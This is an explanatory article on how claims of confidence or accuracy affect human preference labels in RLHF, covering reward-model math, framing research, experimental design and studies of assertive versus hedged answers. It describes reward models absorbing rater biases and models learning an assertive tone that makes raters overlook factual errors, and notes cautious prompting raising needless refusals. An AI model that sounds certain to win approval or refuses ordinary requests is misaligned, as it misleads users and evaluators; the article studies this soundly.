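# How claims of confidence or accuracy affect human preference judgments of AI answers

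## What is a preference label, and how can an answer be described as confident or accurate?

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt (the question or instruction a user types) a person chose. That person is called a rater, annotator or labeler. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to train chat systems, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training works only as well as raters' choices track the quality of the responses, and raters may also react to other things. For example, an answer can be described as confident in its own text, with words such as "I am certain", or by a note beside it on the screen, such as "high confidence". If either description makes people choose the answer more often, the labels partly record the effect of the description, and a model trained on them may learn the same tendency.

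Developers rely on choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the book, gives a small example. The prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering: molecules in the air scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff" and concludes that it is basically just physics. The rater picks A. The resulting preference label consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

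Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Trainers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the rater chose.

A preference label does not show that the chosen response is true. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often only the better of the two shown; both can be wrong, and a model can still learn from the pair. A choice alone also does not show the rater's reason. One rater may choose a response because it is clear and another because a note beside it read "verified", but both choices produce the same label.

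The next step is a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response together. They then fit it to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side of the formula is the probability that a rater picks A. On the right side, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, called the reward margin. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the margin is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same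 prediction. A margin of zero gives 50 in 100.

The formula comes from giving each response a positive "strength" and setting the chance of choosing A equal to A's share of the total strength. If strength is e raised to the power of the score, A's strength is 7.39 and B's is 2.72, so the chance of choosing A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is again 0.73.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that it gives the raters' choices the highest possible probability. For each label, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A. If the rater had chosen B, it would be 1.31, and the adjustment would be larger and push the scores the other way. Each label has a small effect, but these effects add up to a large one when many raters share a habit, whatever the habit is. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what ends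 up in the single number: helpfulness, tone, length, the rater's culture, the interface, and "whatever the framing of the comparison nudged them toward". Lambert gives this list as a teacher's warning, without measurements, but it follows from how fitting works.

Finally, developers use the scores to train the chat system itself. The system writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training changes the system so that the scores rise. Lambert writes the goal as

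J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the system in training, x a prompt, y its response, and E[r(x, y)] the average score. The second term is a penalty that grows as the system drifts from π_ref, the version it started from, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. A cheaper alternative is rejection sampling, in which developers generate several responses to each prompt and use the scores to select the material for further training. Either way, no rater needs to look at these new responses. The reward model stands in for the raters, including for whatever moved them that had little to do with the answers.

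Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, not a law of nature. One simplification important here is that the score depends only on the prompt and the response, with no term for how anyone described the response to the rater. If 73 in 100 raters choose A when they see only the two texts, and 85 in 100 choose it when a note recommends it, no single margin fits both figures.

### Three places for a claim of confidence

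A rater might be asked to compare two responses, "Canberra" and "Sydney", to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Canberra is correct, but many people would guess Sydney, so a rater who can't check the answer might well look for help deciding.

An in-text claim is a statement of confidence or accuracy inside the response itself, such as "Sydney. I am certain." or "Sydney (confidence 9/10)". A hedge is wording that expresses doubt, such as "I think it is Canberra." The reward model receives this wording with the rest of the response, so the wording can directly raise or lower the score.

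A tag is a description shown beside the response but not part of it, such as "high confidence" or "verified accurate" next to the answer "Sydney". An ordinary reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so it is trained on choices the tag may have caused even though the tag isn't in its input. Little is known about how much such small changes affect preference data. Lambert describes the design of rating interfaces as more art than science, with little study of their subtle effects.

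The third possibility is a statement about the system that wrote the answer, such as "this model is right 90% of the time". It isn't specific to the answer "Sydney", and taken literally it implies that one answer in ten is wrong. If the same model wrote both responses, the statement applies equally to "Canberra" and "Sydney" and gives no reason to prefer either. This is common in training, since developers prefer to collect labels on responses from the family of models they are currently improving. It is less common on a public site such as Arena, where people compare the answers of competing models. On screen, a statement about the system may still look much like a tag, and a rater in a hurry could easily read "90%" as the chance that this answer is right.

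Confidence and accuracy also differ from each other. If a system assigns a high probability to the false answer "Sydney", a tag reporting high confidence would be true, but a tag reading "Verified accurate" would be false. People may treat the two expressions as near-synonyms, but that needs to be tested by experiment. An experiment on hedges cannot establish how tags affect judgments, because a hedge changes the text that people are judging and a tag does not.

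### Attribute framing

Psychologists have studied for decades how descriptions change judgments, mostly under the name "framing". In their review of the field, *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) complain that the term has no single good definition, because different disciplines have used "frame" to mean structures of memory, word meanings and ways of putting a message. The narrower term "framing effect" comes from research on judgment and decisions. It means the change in judgment that results from describing the same content differently.

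Even in that narrow sense, framing covers several effects. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that the literature looked contradictory because researchers had used one word for different processes. One of these is attribute framing, in which an experimenter describes one attribute of an object or event in either positive or equivalent negative terms. People judge it more favorably when the wording is positive. Ground beef gets better ratings as "75% lean" than as "25% fat", and research teams receive more money when a report gives their success rate instead of their failure rate.

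Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested a typical case in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. They asked students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and to rate a player's value on a slider scored from 0 to 10. Students who read that he "made 40% of his shots" gave him 4.93 on average, while those who read that he "missed 60%" gave him 3.42. An exact counterpart for AI would be to tell some people that a model is right 90% of the time and others that it is wrong 10% of the time.

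Framing a choice between risks is a different, better-known effect. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects* sets out the standard problem in full. A disease threatens 600 people, and there are two programmes against it. One will save 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain option. Another group is told about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people will die for certain under the first and there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 will die under the second. This group tends to choose the gamble. The expected number of survivors is 200 in every case, so the wording changes people's willingness to take a risk.

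The disease problem would be a poor model for a rater comparing two AI answers. Both involve two options, but nothing in the rater's task corresponds to a sure thing and a gamble with the same expected result. The description concerns a quality of an answer, its reliability, so it is much closer to the lean beef example. The disease result is also less solid than its fame suggests. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports that the pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention only good outcomes, only bad ones or both.

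### When a description carries information

The usual argument that framing effects are mistakes comes from Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who devised the disease problem. They held that equivalent descriptions must lead to identical decisions, and that any theory of rational choice has to assume this. On this view, a person who prefers 75% lean beef to 25% fat beef has made a mistake, because both descriptions mean the same thing.

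Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, object that the argument relies on the wrong kind of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each entails the other. But a listener learns from the speaker's choice of description as well as from its content, because speakers do not choose at random. An effect counts against someone's rationality only if the descriptions are information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them permits no inference relevant to the decision. This notion comes from Sher and McKenzie's *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006).

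In an earlier experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to describe a cup with liquid up to the middle as "half empty" if it had started out full. Suppose people say "half empty" 70% of the time when the cup started out full and 30% of the time when it started out empty, and "half full" otherwise. If both histories are equally common, a listener should put the probability that the cup started out full at 70% after hearing "half empty" and 30% after hearing "half full". In general, if speakers are more likely to use a description when some condition holds than when it doesn't, hearing the description makes the condition more probable. This follows from Bayes' rule and needs no special assumption about psychology.

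Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences actually produce framing effects. Some students read about the basketball player in one of the two wordings and estimated what percentage of shots a typical player makes. The average estimate was 42% among those who had read "made" and 49% among those who had read "missed". The experimenters passed each estimate on to another student, who saw the player's record in both wordings and then rated him. Although these second students saw both wordings, they rated the player 5.50 if their estimate came from the "made" group and 4.46 if it came from the "missed" group.

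The inference alone was therefore enough to produce a framing effect, but it may not be the only cause. The older explanation is that "lean" and "made" call up pleasant associations, and these may also contribute. The passed-on effect was about half the size of the direct one (standardised differences of 0.40 and 0.81), though this gap could have been due to chance. More recent evidence also favours inference in at least some cases. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys are the standard. People who were better at detecting such implications were also more likely to endorse them after reading.

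Tags are even less like pure frames than the cases above. "75% lean" and "25% fat" entail each other, but "Verified accurate" adds a claim that a blank space doesn't make, and that claim may be true. Suppose somebody looked up the capital of Australia and the tag beside "Canberra" reports the result. A rater who has never heard of Canberra and chooses it because of the tag has used relevant information. Now suppose an experimenter tossed a coin to decide which answer to tag, and put the same tag beside "Sydney". The rater may react in the same way, but this tag has no connection with which answer is right. A rise in choices for tagged answers looks the same in both cases. Whether it counts as an error depends on how the tags were assigned and what the rater could know about that.

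The same holds for words inside a response. The phrase "I am certain" is useful to a reader if the answers in which a system uses it are right more often than the ones it hedges. If the phrase appears equally often in right and wrong answers, readers can't use it to judge whether an answer is right.

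## How is the effect measured, and when is it an error?

An experimenter can measure how much a confidence or accuracy tag changes people's choices by randomly assigning the tag to answers. To show that people are wrong to follow the tag, the experimenter needs a separate test that compares what people believe with what the tag justifies believing.

### Swapping the tag

An experimenter can measure the effect by showing many raters the same prompt and the same two responses, A and B, with a "high confidence" tag beside A for a random half of the raters and beside B for the rest. If raters choose A more often when A has the tag, the cause is either the tag or chance, because nothing else differs systematically between the two halves. Random placement is essential. On a real site, tagged answers might win because the system tags its better answers. Experimenters have made the same kind of swap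 with tags that name a human or an AI as the author.

In an invented example, raters choose A 62% of the time when A has the tag and 48% when B has it, with 400 judgments in each arm. The effect of moving the tag from B to A is 14 percentage points.

It helps to put this on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model as well. The log-odds of choosing A are ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 with the tag on A and ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08 with the tag on B, a gap of 0.57. Moving the tag takes it away from B and gives it to A, so a single tag is worth half the gap, or about 0.28. As a formula:

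P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γt)

Here t is 1 if the tag is beside A, −1 if it is beside B and 0 if there is no tag, and γ is the strength of the tag. The invented figures give γ = 0.28 and a margin between the responses themselves of 0.20. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for correcting position bias in AI judges, recounts that statisticians have long added a similar term for the order in which people see two options. Using log-odds makes it easier to compare the tag's effect across different pairs. With γ = 0.28, moving the tag from B to A raises A's share of choices by 14 points when raters are almost evenly split, but by less than 3 points when the margin is 3 and nearly everyone already prefers A.

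A third group of raters, the blind condition, sees no tags. The formula predicts that 55% of them will choose A, since σ(0.20) is 0.55. If 60% chose A instead, the simple formula would be wrong, and the tag would help A only a little and B a lot. The experimenter can detect this only with the blind condition, which also provides the preference labels that raters would have produced without tags.

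The design is more informative if the experimenter knows which response is right. Suppose A is "Canberra" and B is "Sydney". Raters then choose correctly 62% of the time when the tag is on the right answer and 48% of the time when it is on the wrong one. The average is 55%, the same as the prediction for raters who see no tags. Someone who checked only the labels' overall accuracy would conclude that the tags had no effect, although moving the tag changes at least 14 in every 100 choices. An experimenter who uses many questions, and tags right answers on some trials and wrong answers on others, can also see whether the tag has a larger effect on wrong answers or on questions that raters can't check.

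A further group of raters should see a neutral note of the same size, such as a reference number, because a coloured note might attract attention whatever its wording. The difference between this group's preferences and those of raters who saw the claim of confidence then measures the effect of the claim.

### How many judgments are enough?

The standard error of the 14-point difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.48 × 0.52/400), or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 7 to 21 points. Zero is well outside this interval, but the true effect could be half or one and a half times the estimate.

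This calculation treats the judgments as independent, as if 800 people had each made one choice. Studies usually ask each rater to judge many pairs, with A standing for the response from one particular system. One rater might follow every tag and another might distrust them all, so twenty choices by the same person provide less information than single choices by twenty people. If a rater always does the same thing, the last nineteen choices add no information.

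The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 400 judgments in each arm then carry about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 2 to 26 points.

That version of the correction applies when each rater sees tags only on A or only on B. Giving every rater some pairs of each kind is better, because any general preference a rater has for A then cancels out. Raters still differ in how strongly they react to tags, so recruiting more people usually helps more than asking the same people for more judgments.

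In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, which produced 15,000 ratings but only 100 independent raters. When they analysed which features of a prompt raised the ratings, they gave each rater a separate baseline so that someone who rated everything high would not distort the result. Pairs that share an instruction are also unlikely to be fully independent, and the human study in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) drew its 750 pairs from just 25 instructions.

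The experimenter could also show each rater the same pair twice, moving the tag to the other answer in between. Some raters will change their minds for no reason, so the effect is the share who switch toward the newly tagged answer minus the share who switch away from it. If 20 out of 100 raters switch toward it and 6 switch away, the effect is 14 points, not 26. The drawback, which has long worried survey researchers, is that raters may remember their first choice or work out what the experiment is about. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cites a 2021 finding by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston that measuring people repeatedly makes estimates more precise without biasing the average effect. But moving a tag from one answer to the other is an unusually obvious manipulation, so that finding may not apply here.

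### When is it wrong to follow a tag?

Suppose a system tags 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones as "confident". A rater sees two answers, A and B, and knows that exactly one is right but has no idea which. Only A has the tag. What probability should the rater assign to A being right?

If A is right, the chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, because the right answer has to receive a tag and the wrong one has to miss out. If B is right, the chance is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is right is

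0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73

Much of the evidence for A comes from the missing tag on B. A rater who learned only that A had a tag, and nothing about B, should give A a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. The calculation also assumes that the system tags each answer separately. If both answers have the tag, or neither does, the probability stays at 50%.

If a coin toss decides which answer gets the tag, both answers are equally likely to get it, so the probability should stay at 50%. A rater who knows about the coin toss and still believes more strongly in the tagged answer has made an error.

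The difference between the share of raters who choose the tagged answer and 73% doesn't show whether they overreacted or underreacted. A rater who wants the right answer and thinks the tagged answer is 73% likely to be right should pick it every time. If all raters were in this position, the tagged answer would win 100% of the choices without anyone making a mistake. Raters who picked it only 73% of the time would be right in about 60% of cases, instead of 73%.

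Prior knowledge complicates the comparison further. Suppose a rater is 80% sure of "Sydney" and then sees the tag on "Canberra" alone. The tag multiplies the odds on Canberra by 0.32/0.12, or about 2.7, raising them from 1:4 to about 2:3. The rater should now give Canberra a 40% chance, up from 20%, but still choose Sydney. If raters differ in what they already know, almost any share of choices could be reasonable.

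*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out the conditions under which an experimenter can call a decision biased. Participants must know what their options are, how their choice will be scored, and enough about how the signal relates to the truth to work out the best response. The scoring matters because the best choice may not be the one that suits the most likely outcome. In the paper's example, a person decides whether to book a flight that might be late. Booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking earns −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. A person who thinks there is a 40% chance of a delay should not book, even though the flight will probably be on time.

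An ordinary preference task has no such score. Raters are asked to pick the "better" response, which one person may take to mean more accurate and another to mean clearer. So an experimenter who wants to test for error should ask for probabilities as well as choices, and pay for the probabilities using a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they believe. With squared error, for example, a rater who is 73% confident in A expects a penalty of 0.20 for reporting 73%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.27 for claiming certainty. The experimenter can compare the reported probabilities directly with the Bayesian answer.

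Hullman and her co-authors reviewed 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI assistance. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to justify such conclusions in at least one condition. A typical omission is an explanation of what a confidence figure means. A "high confidence" tag has this problem because it doesn't state how often such answers are wrong.

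Random tags raise the same difficulty if raters don't know the tags are random, because they may reasonably infer something from a tag, as Sher and McKenzie argued about frames. A good experiment would therefore tell some raters that the tags were placed by coin flip, tell others the true 80% and 60% rates of an informative tag, and check that both groups understood. If the effect persisted among raters who knew about the coin flip, it would be hard to defend as a reasonable inference.

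Raters may not see their own responses as errors. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe recent findings that participants often don't think it unreasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that arguments for and against the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision have little effect on their views. This is a fair point when people can infer something from the wording, but a rater who relies on a tag they know to be random is still making an error.

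The effect can matter to a developer even when it isn't an error. Raters who follow an informative tag may well give more accurate labels, but those labels partly repeat what the tagging system already reported, and the developer may have wanted the raters' own opinion of the text.

### Other explanations for a difference

Raters may guess what the experiment is about and try to help, especially when one of two answers has a conspicuous label. Social scientists call this an experimenter demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it by repeating five experimental designs from political science with over 12,000 participants. Telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers hoped to find did not change the treatment effects. Even paying people to respond as the researchers expected did not reliably change the results.

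The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays a suggestion from a researcher named Sood that perhaps participants don't act on the researchers' aims because they are hardly reading. If so, there is less reason to worry that participants in an experiment with tags are trying to give the researchers the result they want. But people who skim the instructions probably skim the answers too, and a short tag may then be the only thing they take in.

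De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson advise in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design normally deals with the problem, and that researchers can otherwise estimate how much demand might matter. For example, they can tell some raters that the experimenter expects tagged answers to win and others that the experimenter expects them to lose. If the tag has nearly the same effect in both groups, raters' guesses about what the experimenter wants can't explain much of it. In paid annotation, though, trying to please the company is part of the ordinary situation. A worker who thinks the company wants the "high confidence" answer to win may choose it for that reason, and the company will record the choice as a preference like any other.

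In-text claims bring a different problem, because the experimenter has to change the response itself. It is easy to turn "I think it is Canberra" into "It is certainly Canberra", but rewriting a longer answer may also drop a caveat, add a reason or improve the grammar. Raters might then prefer the confident version because it is better written. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that guard against this problem, though on language models instead of people. Each test has a control version and a treatment version that differ in a chosen element. To test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, the researchers asked for a budget allocation in both versions, but in the treatment version they first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than, say, 87%. Their software generated the shared details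 once and copied them into both versions, so that the scenario stayed the same. Experimenters studying confidence could likewise add or remove a single sentence and have experts check that the factual claims are unchanged.

Order is easier to control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people may favor what comes first or last, and that earlier items may serve as anchors for later ones. If the tagged response were always on the left, a preference for the left would look like an effect of the tag. Randomizing position separately from the tag solves this and gives four versions of each pair.

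The size of order effects depends on the task. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI evaluators across several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options flipped. Human verdicts stayed the same in over 90% of these repeats on average. If up to 10% of verdicts changed and every change favored the same side, the order effect could reach 10 points, not far below the invented effect of the tag. This probably didn't happen, since raters didn't generally favor either option.

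An overall choice doesn't show whether a rater found the tagged response more believable or just used the tag to break a tie. It can also hide that both responses are bad. In *PARIKSHA*, human raters still picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where human annotators had marked both responses as containing made-up content. The experimenter can ask separate questions about accuracy, clarity and overall quality, or compare the errors that ordinary raters notice with those that experts find. But asking about accuracy reminds people to think about it, so that question should come after the overall choice or go to a separate group.

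### Inconsistent raters

All of these designs assume that raters already have a preference that the tag can change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they may not, because some ratings express no real preference and others express one made up on the spot from whatever stands out. They cite examples from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

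These examples come from 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't tell from them how common such behaviour is. They do show that an experimenter needs to know how much ratings vary when nothing has changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey on wording. Fifteen people scored some AI responses and rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair were meant to make the same request in different words. Ratings differed by an average of 17.7 points between the wordings. The difference was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025), but for the other it was smaller and could easily be chance.

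This is very thin evidence. The reported average and standard deviation imply shifts of roughly 26 and 10 points for the two pairs. With 15 participants and a p-value of 0.025, the 95% interval for the larger shift would run from about 4 to 48 points. The average also uses the size of each shift without its direction, so it would be above zero even if wording had no effect. With this much noise, two identical prompts would typically appear to differ by about 8 points.

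Another figure is hard to reconcile with the mean shift of 17.7 points. About 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. Even if those two had moved the full 99 points on both pairs, the other 13 would have to have moved about 5 points on average in the same direction to produce that mean.

The wordings are questionable too. One prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its partner asks for detailed steps and omits that assurance. By the researchers' own guidelines, adding or removing information makes a pair invalid as a test of framing. More importantly, participants rated how harmful a request was rather than choosing between two responses, and no response came with a claim of confidence or accuracy. The survey is therefore at most a reason to run a proper experiment.

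The same authors also identified three pairs of prompts in the *PluriHarms* data that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. This percentage doesn't measure the size of a framing effect, because it counts changes in both directions, and only a shift in a common direction would push the labels systematically one way. For two requests about overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. For the two requests about security research, 22% gave scores that far apart, but the changes almost cancelled out, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3.

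In their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changes whether the majority calls a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They called a rater inconsistent if that person's scores varied a lot within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to how much they varied within random groups of prompts the same person had rated. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. To determine the majority classification, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether most of them called it harmful, with 50 points as the threshold.

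The headline figure appears to add two separate comparisons with a sample from all raters. When only consistent raters took part, 17 of the 150 prompts changed classification, and when only inconsistent raters did, 11 changed. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only the first 17, or 11.3%.

The 11.3% figure needs some care because Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts, 64% of which come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. On such prompts, a majority vote of five raters can easily flip by chance, and drawing raters from random halves of the group would show how often. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices the differences may score as less consistent than one who calls everything in the theme dangerous. Ghafouri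 and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Still, the result shows that the choice of raters can change the labels even when every description stays the same, which is one more reason to assign raters to the tagged and blind conditions at random.

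## Do people prefer answers that are worded with confidence?

People tend to rate an answer lower when its wording expresses doubt. The evidence that they reward explicit statements of certainty is much weaker, and in one large set of recorded choices, answers with such statements did slightly worse than plain ones. None of these results comes from an experiment in which raters chose between two responses that differed only in how confidently they were worded. Some experiments changed little besides the wording, but they measured belief or trust instead of preference.

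### Telling a model to sound sure

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some responses, they added one of four hidden instructions: to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic; to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive; to use simple language; or to use complex language. Responses with no added instruction served as a baseline.

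The raters were native English speakers from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. They saw two responses at a time but scored each separately, so the results are ratings, not strictly preference labels. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group looked for seven kinds of error, such as factual errors, refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting something in the prompt. A third group rated how assertive and how complex each response was. Altogether they judged 1,500 responses.

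Responses that seemed more assertive to one group tended to get higher quality scores from another, with a correlation of 0.68. The cautious instruction produced the lowest quality scores, while the assertive one produced scores slightly above the baseline.

The cautious instruction changed much more than the tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier part of the study a refusal lowered the quality score more than any other error. When the researchers asked one model how to make sloe gin, the cautious response was a disclaimer and an outline of how to make ordinary gin, while the assertive one was a recipe. A rater who wants sloe gin has a good reason to prefer the recipe. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlation does not establish the direction of cause, since people may perceive a response as assertive because it is good.

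Their results on overlooked errors, which exclude refusals, are more persuasive. Since the instructions could also change how many errors a response really contained, the researchers checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error and used their own counts as an "expert" standard. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found an error.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: raters | Inconsistency: researchers |
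|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters found the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, but the researchers found more errors in those than in the cautious or baseline ones. The researchers counted about eleven times as many errors as the raters did in assertive responses, and less than twice as many in cautious ones.

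The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for each pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. Raters working that quickly may well have relied on tone to judge the responses.

The researchers' counts rest on few responses. The 300 responses were split over five conditions, which makes 60 per condition before removing refusals, and the percentages for factual errors match 14 of 57 assertive responses and 6 of 48 cautious ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 27 percentage points, so the assertive responses may not have contained more errors. The comparison with the raters matters more. They found factual errors less often than the researchers did, by 22 points for assertive responses and 5 for cautious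 ones. A rough interval for the difference between those two figures is 2 to 32 points, which only just excludes zero. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise an assertive tone, and they describe their counts as not strictly unbiased.

Another finding suggests how tone might hide errors. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a model's response to a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters seem to form a general impression and then find errors to match it. A confident tone could have the opposite effect, making a response seem good enough that raters don't look for mistakes.

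Even the factual errors that people notice may have little effect on their overall scores. In the earlier part of the study, which covered 900 responses, a factual error lowered the overall score far less than a refusal did. Raters' overall scores were more closely related to factual errors when they had just searched for errors than when they only judged quality.

### Disliking hedges is different from liking certainty

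Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four published datasets of chosen and rejected texts for hedges and for "strengtheners", expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, and hedges in 4.47% and 5.02%.

Both differences are statistically significant but small. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so half of all texts were chosen, compared with about 48% of texts with a strengthener and about 47% of texts with a hedge.

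When the two texts in a pair differed in wording, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

Disliking hedging is different from liking certainty. If people dislike hedging, they should prefer "It is Canberra" to "I think it is Canberra". If they like certainty, they should prefer "It is certainly Canberra" to "It is Canberra". An experiment that compares only "I think" with "certainly" can't distinguish the two, because people would prefer "certainly" in either case. The experiment also needs a plain version, which did best in Zhou and colleagues' data.

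Raters who dislike hedging could push a model toward sounding certain even if they never reward strengtheners such as "certainly". A model that learns to avoid hedges will make more plain statements, and readers take plain statements as confident. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard trivia questions with only the opening words of a system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the system nearly 90% of the time whether the opening contained a strengthener or was plain, but only about 10% of the time when it contained a hedge.

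The raters may have been right to reject hedged texts. Nobody took one response and changed only its hedges, so the hedged texts may simply have been worse. Zhou and colleagues' tests make this plausible. They put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with a request to express certainty or explain the reasoning. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time. A rater who sees one answer of each kind and knows only that exactly one is right could reasonably choose the confident one. By Bayes' rule, it has a 71% chance of being right if these rates apply and the two answers are independent.

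The pairwise figures are also not very consistent with each other. If plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9% and hedged texts trail strengthened ones by 8%, the Bradley–Terry model implies that hedged texts should trail plain ones by about 16%, but the reported figure is 9%. The three comparisons use different prompts and responses, so other differences between the texts probably affect the results. One of the four datasets is also called Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, and if the name is accurate, its "choices" may not be human judgments.

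Responses in newer preference data often differ in how much doubt they express. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three human datasets and found that whether a response "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more" was relevant in 14% of comparisons in MultiPref, 27% in general arena data and 36% in PRISM. This trait covers more than hedging words, and the figures measure how often it was relevant, not which response people preferred. But they suggest that even a modest dislike of doubt could affect many labels.

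### Belief, reliance and trust

Experiments on belief and trust have controlled the wording more tightly, but they did not measure preference. A person can believe one answer and still prefer another because it is clearer, or like an answer and still look up the facts elsewhere.

Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on exactly half the questions. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same, and the experimenters assigned hedges to questions at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

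First-person hedges reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' own accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that first-person hedges work better.

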